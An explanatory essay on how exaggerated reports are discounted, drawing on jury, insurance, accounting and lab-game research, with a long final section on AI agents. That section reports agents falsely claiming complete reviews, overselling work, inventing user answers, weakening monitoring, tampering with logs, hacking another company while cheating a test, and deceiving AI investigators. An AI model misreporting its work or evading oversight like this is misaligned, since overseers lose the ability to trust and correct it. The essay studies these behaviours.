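In experiments, exaggerated numbers influence people a lot. Psychologists attribute this to *anchoring*, the tendency of a number that people have just considered to pull their own estimates toward it, even if they know it is irrelevant. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, expect that asking people whether the average temperature in San Francisco is above or below 558 degrees would influence their estimates of the real average, even though nobody could take 558 for a hint. Researchers have often studied anchoring in legal decisions, and Palo Alto University summarizes a meta-analysis of 29 such studies with 8,549 participants.

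The best-known study of damages is *The More You Ask for, the More You Get* (1996), by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein. According to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, 56 mock jurors considered a case in which the plaintiff blamed a contraceptive pill for her cancer. Each juror received the same evidence and one of four damages requests.

| Demand | Average award | Award as a share of the demand |
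|---|---|---|
| $100 | $990 | 990% |
| $20,000 | $36,000 | 180% |
| $5 million | $440,000 | 9% |
| $1 billion | $490,000 | 0.05% |

Asking for $5 million brought the plaintiff 12 times as much as asking for $20,000, even though these jurors did not take her demands at face value. They cut the $5 million demand by 91%, and when she asked for $20,000 or less, they awarded more than she asked for. Only about 14 people saw each demand, so the small difference between the last two awards means little.

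The American Medical Association's article *Why “anchoring” practices that push up jury awards must end* describes a later experiment, the 2017 study *Time is Money*, in which participants watched a video of a mock malpractice trial. Those who heard no figure for the plaintiff's noneconomic losses, such as pain, awarded $473,489 on average, compared with $1.9 million among those who heard the lawyer ask for $5 million.

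The second group cut the demand by 62% but still awarded four times as much as the first. If the first group's average is the benchmark, the lawyer exaggerated by about $4.5 million and the second group removed $3.1 million of that, or just over two-thirds. Admissions staff made a similar mistake, correcting for only about half of a college's lenient grading.

But the benchmark is unreliable. The defense lawyers Behrens, Silverman and Appel (2021) report that the median award without a demand was only $225,000, so a few jurors must have given far more than the rest. They and the association, whose members are the defendants in malpractice cases, have an interest in limiting what plaintiffs' lawyers may ask for.

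Anchoring can affect even professional judges. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) describes an experiment by Jeffrey Rachlinski, a Cornell law professor, in which Canadian trial judges set damages for pain and suffering in an invented case. He reminded half of them that Canadian law capped such damages at $300,000. Those judges awarded about $100,000 on average, twice as much as the others.

The cap was a fact about the law that nobody had exaggerated, so even a judge who corrected perfectly for claimants' motives would have had nothing to correct. The number still had an effect. An overseer who knows exactly how much an agent inflates can therefore still estimate too high because they read the agent's figure first. Forming an estimate before opening the report might help.

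### Demands that go too far

A plaintiff who asks for too much may lose the jurors' trust, which works like a lying cost. LexBlog notes that lawyers tend to be cautious about compensation demands because jurors feel able to judge what an injury deserves, so asking for $20 million for a minor injury could alienate them.

*Be Careful What You Ask For* (2000), by Mollie Marti and Roselle Wissler, found that asking for too much in damages can reduce the award. Mock jurors considered requests of $1.5 million, $15 million or $25 million for pain and suffering, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*. The average award was highest after the $15 million request and lowest after the $1.5 million request. The $25 million request led to a lower average than the $15 million request because people thought it overreached. The magazine, which is written for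 plaintiffs' lawyers, advises readers to aim moderately high.

A $25 million demand put jurors off in this experiment, yet a $1 billion demand did no visible harm in Chapman and Bornstein's. The cases differed, and how greedy a demand seems presumably depends on the injury. Chapman and Bornstein also had only 14 people per demand, so they could have missed a moderate fall.

But a high demand can be worth making even if the plaintiff loses some trust. A plaintiff's average return is the chance of winning multiplied by the average award, so a demand that doubles the award raises that return unless it also at least halves the chance of winning.

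In 2016, John Campbell and three colleagues measured both effects. Their mock jurors saw a shortened malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for noneconomic losses. The defense ignored the demand, attacked it as outrageous, or suggested that any award should be only $50,000. The researchers then combined each juror's answers with those of 11 randomly chosen others to simulate a jury's verdict.

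The higher demand made jurors slightly less willing to hold the defendant liable, but it raised awards so much that the plaintiff still received much more on average. None of the three defense replies did much to counter the $5 million demand, though the choice of reply made some difference when the plaintiff asked for $250,000. Naming a lower figure did not make jurors in this experiment more likely to find the defendant liable, although many defense lawyers fear that it looks like an admission of fault.

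The failed attack on the plaintiff's demand is discouraging for overseers. Calling the demand outrageous warned readers to discount it, and they presumably agreed that it was high. But they still had to choose a figure of their own, and the demand seems to have influenced their choice.

### What real juries do

*Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (Diamond, Murphy and colleagues, 2011) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that extreme demands may not have much undue influence. The study examined how real jurors reacted to lawyers' figures in 31 cases that ended in damages for 33 plaintiffs. The deliberations showed that jurors often thought the plaintiff's demand was outrageous as well as irrelevant, and their verdicts reflected this. They reacted worst to demands for pain and suffering, which also influenced them less than demands backed by more objective evidence.

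Part of the conflict disappears once we recognize that a large discount can still be too small. The mock jurors who cut a $5 million demand to $1.9 million would also have seemed severe to a listener. They could have called the demand outrageous, rejected most of it, and still awarded far more than they would have without it.

Real cases can't show whether this happened. Lawyers ask for more when the injuries are worse, and nobody sees what the same jury would have awarded after a lower demand. The sample also leaves out cases in which the jury awarded nothing, where an extreme demand might have hurt the plaintiff most.

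On the other hand, real jurors could be better at discounting than the members of Campbell's simulated juries, who never met. Real jurors talk to each other, so one juror's objection to a figure can sway the rest. They also hear much more evidence and know that somebody will have to pay what they award.

Jurors' distrust of demands for pain and suffering is harder to explain by anchoring, which should be strongest when people have little other information. Perhaps jurors treat a demand backed by medical bills as evidence and a demand for pain and suffering as an unsupported claim. An overseer may likewise be better at discounting "this design is excellent" than "all 212 tests pass", even if both are exaggerated.

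The experiments are better evidence on whether exaggeration raises awards, because they change the demand and hold the case fixed. The study of real juries suggests that the effect in court is smaller than the fourfold increase in the 2017 experiment.

None of this shows that lawyers exaggerate *because* they expect a discount. If a higher demand brings a higher award, a lawyer gains from demanding more even without ever having thought about the jury's distrust. A jury can choose any figure, unlike an arbitrator who has to pick one side's final offer.

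### Insurers and padded claims

Insurers regularly receive exaggerated claims, and they can decide in advance how to pay them. *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (1998), by Keith Crocker and John Morgan, derives the best payment rule when claimants can exaggerate a loss at some cost to themselves. The insurer should overpay small losses, underpay large ones, and tolerate some exaggeration.

Suppose that padding an insurance claim by *i* dollars costs the claimant *i*²/4,000 dollars in effort, extra medical visits and risk. The next dollar of padding then costs *i*/2,000 dollars. If the insurer pays claims in full, claimants pad until that cost reaches a dollar, at $2,000. If it pays 60 cents for each dollar claimed, they stop at $1,200. Someone who lost $5,000 then claims $6,200 and receives $3,720, so adding a flat $1,280 to every payment would cover that person's loss exactly.

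| True loss | Claim | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,200 | $2,600 |
| $5,000 | $6,200 | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | $11,200 | $8,000 |

The flatter rule reduces the cost of padding from $1,000 to $360 per claimant. But it undercompensates large losses, which people most need insurance for, so the insurer shouldn't flatten payments too far. The insurer also has to verify that an accident happened, because under this rule a claimant with no loss would collect $2,000.

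This is the weak response that Frankel and Kartik recommend. Insurers can commit to it more easily than most overseers because they can write the rule into their policies and apply it to thousands of claims.

In *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (2002), Crocker and Sharon Tennyson compared the theory with actual settlements of injury claims after car accidents. Insurers' payments rose less with the claimed loss when the injury was easy to exaggerate, such as a sprain. Insurers thus seem to discount claims proportionally, as the theory recommends, and more heavily where they have more reason to expect exaggeration.

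Settlements alone can't show how claimants respond to these discounts. Paying 60 cents on the dollar reduces padding by claimants who want as much money as possible, but a claimant who wants only to recover a $5,000 loss would pad the claim to $8,333 if there were no flat payment.

### Do investors see through overstated earnings?

Company accounts allow a test that claims for damages don't. If investors discount exaggerated earnings by the right amount, the exaggeration should not predict how the shares perform later. If they believe the accounts, the shares will be overpriced at first and will underperform as the truth comes out.

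Much of the research concerns *seasoned equity offerings*, in which a company already listed on the stock market sells new shares. The company wants a high price for them, so it has a reason to make its recent earnings look good. It can do this through *accruals*, the part of reported earnings not received in cash, such as sales that customers have yet to pay for.

Kim and Park (2005), in *Pricing of Seasoned Equity Offers and Earnings Management*, describe a standard way to estimate the exaggeration. A company's total accruals are its earnings minus the cash from its operations. Some accruals are normal, so researchers first predict them from the company's size and growth:

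expected accruals/*A* = *a*₀/*A* + *a*₁(Δ*R* − Δ*C*)/*A* + *a*₂*P*/*A*

Here *A* is the company's total assets in the previous quarter, Δ*R* is the change in its revenue, Δ*C* is the change in what customers owe it, and *P* is the value of its property and equipment. Researchers estimate the weights *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂ from other companies in the same industry that are not selling shares. Subtracting Δ*C* keeps credit sales, which are easy to exaggerate, from making high accruals look normal.

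*Discretionary* accruals are actual accruals minus expected accruals. If a company with assets of $100 million has accruals of $3 million and the formula predicts $1 million, its discretionary accruals are $2 million. This is a rough measure of exaggeration, since an honest company can have unusual accruals too.

In 1998, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and T. J. Wong found high discretionary accruals around share offerings, followed by poor returns and weak operating results. Srinivasan Rangan reported the same pattern that year. All four researchers concluded that investors had naively projected the overstated earnings into the future. Teoh, Welch and Wong found a similar pattern when companies first sold shares to the public. Over the next three years, shares in companies with aggressive accounting returned about 20 to 30 percentage points less than shares in companies with conservative accounting.

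Shivakumar (2000), in *Do firms mislead investors by overstating earnings before seasoned equity offerings?*, also finds that companies overstate earnings, but concludes that investors infer the exaggeration and correct for it when a company announces its offering. Shivakumar attributes the earlier finding that investors are naive to badly specified tests, and suggests that companies that overstate earnings may simply be responding rationally to how they expect the market to react.

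If that is right, share offerings work like the 20-point example, and companies exaggerate in advance to cancel the markdown investors apply to any company selling shares. But Shivakumar's evidence for this is indirect. The data show exaggeration followed by a correction, which is also what we would see if managers had tried to fool investors and failed.

Kim and Park address the dispute by looking at the price of new shares, which companies usually sell slightly below the market price. In the 1990s, the gap between the offer price and that day's closing price averaged about 3%. For offerings between 1989 and 2000, the gap was smaller at companies with high discretionary accruals. If a company sells a million shares at $20.30 instead of $20, and they close at $20.60 either way, it raises an extra $300,000.

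The gap between the offer price and the closing price would not have changed if exaggerated earnings had raised both equally. It would have grown if the banks that help set the offer price had ignored the exaggeration while other investors believed it. Kim and Park conclude that companies with aggressive accounting also push harder for a high offer price and sell their shares at inflated prices. The pattern was clearer at companies that outsiders knew less about.

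That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. A smaller gap shows that a company got closer to the day's closing price, but not that the closing price was too high. Managers who stretch the accounts may also be tougher negotiators, so the exaggeration may not have raised the price at all. The result holds when Kim and Park allow statistically for accounting and pricing decisions that influence each other, but such methods may not fully capture a manager's temperament.

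They also point out that Shivakumar mainly examined how the market reacts to announcements, while companies can keep adjusting their earnings between the announcement and the sale. Investors may therefore correct for the exaggeration they expect at the announcement but miss some of what comes later, which would make both sides partly right. Other work that Kim and Park cite also suggests that investors don't fully correct for exaggeration. The accounts of companies selling shares misled financial analysts, and share prices tended to fall when these companies later announced their earnings.

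Inexperienced buyers are probably not the whole explanation. Kim and Park estimate that institutions such as pension funds buy about 71% of the shares in these offerings, assuming that the entire rise in their holdings that quarter comes from the offering. If prices are too high, these institutions are paying most of the excess.

### Exaggeration in the laboratory

In a laboratory game, researchers know the true level, so they can see exactly how much a report exaggerates and how much the reader discounts it. In *Money talks?*, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) had 220 people play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game for money at the University of Amsterdam.

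In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a random number between 0 and 10 and sent a reader a message on the same scale. The reader then chose a number. Both players started each round with 60 points and lost points according to the model's squared-loss rule, with a bias of 1, 2 or 4 depending on their group. Everyone learned the true number after each round and could look up the last ten rounds of other pairs in their group.

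Senders exaggerated more when their bias was larger, and readers discounted their messages more. Many senders with high numbers claimed 10. Kartik's lying-cost model fitted this behavior better than the cheap-talk model. The table compares the two models for each bias and gives the correlation between senders' messages and readers' choices over the last 20 rounds. The fourth column shows the results of applying Kartik's equations to the lying costs that de Haan and colleagues estimated.

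| Bias | Most that cheap talk could convey | Estimated lying cost *k* | Who should claim 10 | Correlation of message and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above or below 3 | 0.23 | Senders above about 6 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Above or below 1 | About 0.15 | Senders above about 3 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Nothing | About 0.15 | Nearly everyone | 0.45 |

In the fitted model with a bias of 1, a sender whose number is 3 claims about 6.3, and a reader who knows the pattern infers 3. Real players were less exact, but readers' markdowns largely matched senders' exaggeration. Readers also learned more than the best cheap-talk equilibrium allows, clearly with a bias of 1 and less clearly with a bias of 2.

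These readers did much better than the mock jurors, probably because they got more feedback. By the last round, a reader had seen the true number behind 44 earlier messages. A juror typically decides one case and never finds out whether the award was right. Overseers are more like the laboratory readers, and less like jurors, the more regularly they check finished work against reports.

The estimated lying cost is a weak point in the model. It fell as the bias (the gap between the two sides' interests) rose, although a plain dislike of lying should not depend on that gap. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to lie to those whose interests are close to their own. The estimate may also reflect something the model leaves out, such as players' mistakes. Earlier experiments do support some aversion to lying, since people often told the truth when a lie would have paid, especially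 if the lie would have cost the other person a lot.

Senders could also give up points to back their message, and the reader saw how many. They rarely did so when the bias was 1. With a larger bias, senders with high numbers did it more often, presumably because they had no other way to distinguish themselves from everyone else who claimed 10. Senders who gave up points exaggerated less, and readers discounted their messages less. Readers could therefore adjust the discount to the sender instead of applying one rule to every message.

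### Inflating one step at a time

De Haan and colleagues explain informative messages by an aversion to lying, but limited reasoning could also explain them. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang favored limited reasoning in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), which reports an experiment where senders also revealed more than cheap-talk theory predicts.

In their account, people differ in how many steps they think ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest reader believes it. A more sophisticated sender expects to be believed and adds its bias. With a bias of 1, it reports a true 3 as 4. A reader who expects this subtracts 1, so a sender who thinks one step further reports 5. Few people think many steps ahead, so exaggeration stops early and messages remain informative.

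In this account, the sender who reports 5 inflates because it expects the reader to discount the report, which is the loop described in this report's opening example. But Cai and Wang inferred the steps from how people played. A sender who never considered the reader's discount might also report 5, for example because reporting 4 had earned too few points in earlier rounds.

In Amsterdam, exaggeration and discounts both grew slightly over the rounds, as the loop would predict, but we can't tell from this which side was responding to the other. Senders may have been reacting to heavier discounts, or just learning how much they could gain by exaggerating.

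Promises can inflate in the same way. In *Communication in Context* (2018), Alessandra Casella, Navin Kartik and colleagues studied a game in which one player makes another a non-binding offer of a share of $10. The second player then chooses whether to play or take a fixed alternative. If they play, the first player decides how to divide the money. When several players competed to be chosen, they offered more but did not hand over more. The people choosing did not expect more either, and were no more willing to play.

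The readers in this experiment adjusted fully to the higher offers, so on average the exaggeration didn't mislead them. Someone who offered an honest 5 under competition would probably have seemed stingy. But competition also gives people a direct reason to outbid each other, so they might have raised their offers even if nobody had discounted them.

### Has anyone changed the discount itself?

A direct test would change only how much senders expect readers to discount, and none of these studies does that. The damages experiments change the demand and measure how jurors respond, so they don't show how lawyers choose it. The insurance and earnings studies only observe claimants and companies. De Haan and colleagues change the bias, which gives senders more reason to exaggerate regardless of how readers respond, and Casella and colleagues change the competition. All of these results are consistent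 with people inflating to cancel an expected discount, but each has another possible explanation.

The missing experiment would be easy to run, with a computer playing the reader and subtracting a fixed amount that the senders know in advance. In the Amsterdam game with a bias of 1 and a lying cost of 0.23, the formula *i* = (*b* + *d*)/(1 + *k*) predicts that senders would exaggerate by 0.8 points if the computer subtracted nothing and by 2.4 if it subtracted 2, as long as the scale left them room. If the researchers paid senders for every extra point in the computer's estimate, the subtraction should not change how much they exaggerate.

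## Do AI agents inflate their reports, and do they do it strategically?

AI agents would be convenient subjects for such an experiment because software records what they do, so researchers can compare an agent's report with its actual work. Several teams did this in 2026 and found misleading reports at rates from about 2% to 80%, depending largely on what they counted. There is much less evidence on whether agents inflate their reports *because* they expect readers to discount them.

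### Claims to have read every file

OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, gives agents five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files always fit within the model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered.

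Smyth and colleagues credited an agent with reading a file if its tools returned a single line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. An AI judge compared the reports on these 774 incomplete reviews with the list of files read. The agent claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of the reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and unmentioned gaps as misleading, and by that definition 622 of the reports, or 80.4%, were misleading.

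Only the false claims are inflation in the strict sense, since a report that leaves out a gap may contain nothing untrue. Some models mostly did one and some the other, as these examples show:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
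| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 admitted gaps about equally often. When they didn't, Fable usually made a false claim and Grok usually kept quiet.

If every agent that opened all the files said so, a claim of full coverage would have been true in 366 runs and false in 409, so an overseer should have put the chance that it was true at slightly less than half. Subtracting a fixed number of points from the claimed coverage would not have helped, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In Kartik's model, reports bunch at the top like this when senders have little reason not to lie. But an agent that ended every report with "complete" out of habit would produce the same pattern.

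The false claims also hid real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

Some agents delegate parts of a job to subagents. In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required or prohibited this. Agents with subagents covered more files, but they still falsely claimed full coverage in half of their incomplete reviews. A main agent that accepts its subagents' reports without checking them is a credulous overseer. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on such claims unverified.

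These rates come from demanding jobs, where the agent had a large collection of files and could find the defects only by connecting information from several files. Simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behavior, so it is probably less common in ordinary work than these rates suggest.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

Three studies found very different rates in the same data. The data come from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects.

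Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from these sessions against the logs. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim, important or not, was false or went beyond the evidence. In another of their cases, an agent created four to-do items and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen only to 10.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the AI research organization Transluce, reports severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. This figure excludes milder cases. An AI judge looked for statements that would mislead a reasonable user, and a second model challenged every case the judge called severe. A case was severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

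Transluce published the judge's instructions, which show how much this leaves out. In one example of overselling that is not severe, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the link was on a page the agent couldn't see without logging in. In a severe example, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent invented all sixteen and recorded them as the user's decisions.

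Transluce also examined its own employees' coding sessions and found severe overselling in 0.1% of them. It used the same judge and definition, so the difference must come from the sessions themselves, perhaps from different models, tasks or supervision habits.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counts individual claims instead of reports or sessions. An AI judge found no support in the log for 35.3% of the claims. But when the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they agreed with the judge on only 56%, and the judge's errors usually favored the agent. They therefore treat 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it.

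The more reliable finding is that reports left out most of what the agents did. A typical session contained 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and on average a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Reports this short leave an overseer little to check, though no reader would want all 59 actions listed.

Other researchers count only the problems users complain about. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the problems identified. That share grew over time, but the overall rate of problems fell, so false reports didn't necessarily become more common. Such counts may miss the worst cases. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the failures they rated most severe were also those they thought hardest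 to notice.

Agents skip checks much more often than they falsely claim to have done them. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), agents had to state in a fixed field whether they had verified their work, and they made an unsupported claim in 22 of 510 runs under one setup and 32 of 510 under another. By contrast, *Soei* (2026) found no proof of completion for 58% of the to-do items that agents had marked as complete after editing files, though many of those edits may have been fine.

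| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80% |
| *Soei* | Completed to-do items without proof | 58% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Single claims without support in the log | At least 35% |
| *Knowing When to Stop* | Runs with an unsupported claim of verification | 4% to 6% |
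| Zhang | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

The highest figure covers only runs where the agent had something to hide, and would be lower across all runs. Misleading reports made up 55% of all reviews in OverclaimBench.

To judge how far to believe "done", an overseer also needs to know what agents report when the work succeeds. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives rates for both success and failure in long programming projects. Agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed, so their reports were only slightly informative. If half of all steps succeed, such a report raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%. A report that names a shortcoming, or does not claim completion, lowers it to 36%.

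### Confidence that does not track success

Stated confidence can be inflated too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then read each finished solution, without running it, and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
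|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An overseer could subtract 55 points from Gemini's estimates and be right on average, but would still learn almost nothing about which solutions are correct. Given one correct solution and one incorrect one, Gemini would rate the correct one higher only about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. The rates for the other two models were 58% and 55%.

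The researchers also tried a statistical correction for GPT-5.2 Codex, based on the model's results. It reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 points to 1. This discount worked as intended because the model had no information about it and so could not adjust its stated confidence in response.

The results are hard to explain as self-promotion, because the copy that gave the estimate had not done the work. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of another company's model, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Models can also be too pessimistic. Copies of Claude that saw three-quarters of an attempt gave an average estimate of 17%, below the actual success rate of 27%.

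Results for simple questions conflict. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models were most confident when making things up. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) found that on 100 trivia questions, two models gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones about 95% of the time. In the same study, the gap in confidence between true and false statements in biographies was modest. Confidence on short factual questions is therefore a poor guide to confidence on longer work. These figures may also differ for the newest models.

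### How little anyone can check about safety

A safety report usually mixes claims that can be verified from a log, such as "I audited every file", with claims that can't, such as "There are no other vulnerabilities". The security audit in OverclaimBench tests the first claim.

Planting defects helps a little in checking agents' reports. When agents in OverclaimBench had seen all the evidence for a planted defect, they reported it 83% of the time. An agent that truthfully says it read everything relevant and found nothing else could still have missed about one planted defect in six. The test doesn't measure how often agents miss defects that nobody planted.

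The closest measurement from real work is Transluce's count of agents that weakened review or monitoring without permission. Transluce found severe cases in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Some of these agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes. Zhang does not count these false claims separately, though each could be disproved from a log.

No one appears to have measured how often AI agents exaggerate their own safety or that of the systems they build, so overseers have no error rate for working out how much to discount such claims.

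### Is it honest error?

Much of the inflation in programming work looks like ordinary overconfidence. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined what agents did before submitting 55,487 pieces of work. It attributes the inflation to agents testing what they wrote instead of what the user asked for, then believing the work is complete when those tests pass.

*Multi-step SWE* describes the same problem. Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout program that passed every visible test but sized some elements incorrectly. Only 2 of the visible tests covered such elements, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. An agent that writes its own tests may do no better, because any misunderstanding of the task will also appear in its tests.

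A report can also be right about the latest change and wrong about the whole program. In the BOBA tests, agents handled up to 20 requests in a row on the same code. In 84% to 94% of the sequences that reached the 20th request, the code passed the tests for that request. But in 29% to 55% of them, the agent had broken something from an earlier request or the original program.

Honest error is a less plausible explanation when the agent has already seen the evidence against its claim. In one session that Zhang quotes, an agent had to convert a set of tests and noted in its private reasoning that it had removed one that kept failing. It then told the user, with a green check mark, that it had converted the tests. The agents in OverclaimBench likewise had a full record of which files they had opened.

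An agent may have evidence in its working memory and still not use it when it writes its report. Research by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hints at a possible reason. When agents followed their original plan, their reports matched what they had done. The further they strayed from the plan, the more the order of events in their reports resembled the plan instead. A plan lists everything the agent meant to do, so an agent that summarizes its plan will tend to claim too much. The researchers caution that their data do not show intent, or even that the reports got the outcome wrong.

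If inflation were mainly honest error, it should also become rarer as models improve. But Smyth and colleagues found that when a review was incomplete, stronger models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely to mislead as weaker ones in the same family. This is weak evidence because each family included only three models.

### Training for the appearance of success

In his Redwood Research essay on misaligned AIs, Ryan Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He argues that training rewards answers that look successful, so models learn to make their work look successful whether or not it is.

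Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. One is that graders can't tell finished work from a convincing claim, so a model that admits a gap scores lower than one that hides it. The other is that training tasks are so easy that models always finish them. Training then never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when users assign longer tasks. Fixing the first problem requires better graders, but even a perfect grader wouldn't fix the second unless training also included tasks that models fail to finish.

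OpenAI has attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, yet they falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of the runs where their review was incomplete. Perhaps what models learned from impossible tasks did not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

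OverclaimBench doesn't test the training explanation, as the paper acknowledges. The best causal evidence is still Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, in which honest reporting collapsed only when bluffing earned about as much as honesty or more. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but because its models judged short programs rather than reporting on long tasks, it doesn't show how much of today's overclaiming the mechanism causes.

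### How a discounting grader can select for inflation

A grader that distrusts reports could make the problem worse. Suppose a model has done 80% of a task, and its grader, which sees only the report, passes any report of 80% or more. The model nearly always reports 80%, but once in a hundred attempts it happens to report 100%. Both reports pass, so training favors neither.

Now the grader starts subtracting 20 points from each report. A report of 80 counts as 60 and fails, while a report of 100 counts as 80 and passes. If each round of training doubles the odds that the model gives the passing report, the inflated report will make up 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten. This shift can happen even if the model doesn't know about the discount or intend to inflate its reports.

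The grader may have had a good reason to start subtracting, since a model that had done only 60% of the work could pass by claiming 80%. But the same model can still pass after the change by claiming 100%. Once every model claims 100%, the grader can no longer tell from the reports which work is good, and a larger discount would fail every model.

Without a pass mark, a model that earns one point of reward for each point of the reduced figure is in the same position as the worker whose pay rises with the estimate. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't affect its inflation, and halving the figures only slows the drift toward inflated reports. Some training methods remove even that slowing, because they score each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average for the same task, and neither discount changes that score.

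A grader avoids selecting for inflation if a higher claim about the same work never earns a higher reward. For example, it could score the work from the log and its own tests, then deduct points for any difference between the report and that score. The model at 80% would then do best to report 80, and would have to do more of the work to earn a higher reward.

The same idea applies to confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that many tests give zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer also gets zero, a model loses nothing by guessing. The paper proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and scoring it accordingly. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer could earn 1 point and a wrong one could lose 3. A model that is 75% sure then has an expected score of zero if it answers, and a less certain model scores better on average by saying "I don't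 know".

Such a grader needs access to the log and has to use it well. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares reports with logs. It caught 87% of false or unsupported claims, and about 9% of its alarms were wrong. The same model caught only 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. But training a model against the better detector would still reward the 13% that it misses, and those claims might become more common.

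### Do agents respond to the reader?

Even if most inflation is a trained habit, agents could still adjust it to suit the reader. In an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, o3 broke its promise far more often when it believed the grader valued finishing over honesty, so at least one model can make a similar adjustment.

Smyth and colleagues cite a more dramatic example from 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, agents that expected the scorer to read their logs tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear signs of faked actions. If this behavior spreads, overseers will need to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

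An informal experiment varied whether GPT-5 was reporting to a human or an AI. The model played a team leader who had wrongly cleared a warning and could hide the mistake from an investigator. The instructions made clear that the investigator would accept its account without question. GPT-5 deceived a human investigator 56% of the time and an AI investigator 94% of the time. It also inflated performance figures more for an automated reviewer than for a human manager.

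In another version, the investigator was always an AI, but a company director told GPT-5 about the investigation. GPT-5 deceived the investigator in 45 of 50 runs when the director was an AI and in 29 of 50 when the director was human, even though the director never read the report. Its deception therefore seems to have depended on who was ultimately affected, not on how the reader would interpret the report. These results cover only one model in two scenarios, and newer models recognized the tests too often to give clear results.

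*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct link to the economic models. It tested four language models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. In each game, the model was told the true level, its bias and both sides' payoffs, and then sent one message. Each model played once for every combination of 200 true levels, five biases and three sets of instructions, for a total of 12,000 messages.

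The models reported roughly the true level plus their bias. With a bias of 0.04, the average report at a true level of 0.5 was about 0.53, and with a bias of 0.12 it was about 0.58. A reader who knew this could subtract the bias and recover nearly the exact level. On a scale from 0 (messages convey nothing) to 1 (messages reveal the level exactly), the messages scored 0.78 at a bias of 0.12, while the best cheap-talk equilibrium would score 0.18.

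A sender that expects the reader to believe its report does best by adding its bias once, which is the first step in Cai and Wang's account of how people exaggerate. A sender that expected the reader to subtract the bias would add it twice, and the AI models did not. People in de Haan and colleagues' experiment exaggerated more, judging by the model fitted to their play, in which some senders exaggerate by more than three times their bias.

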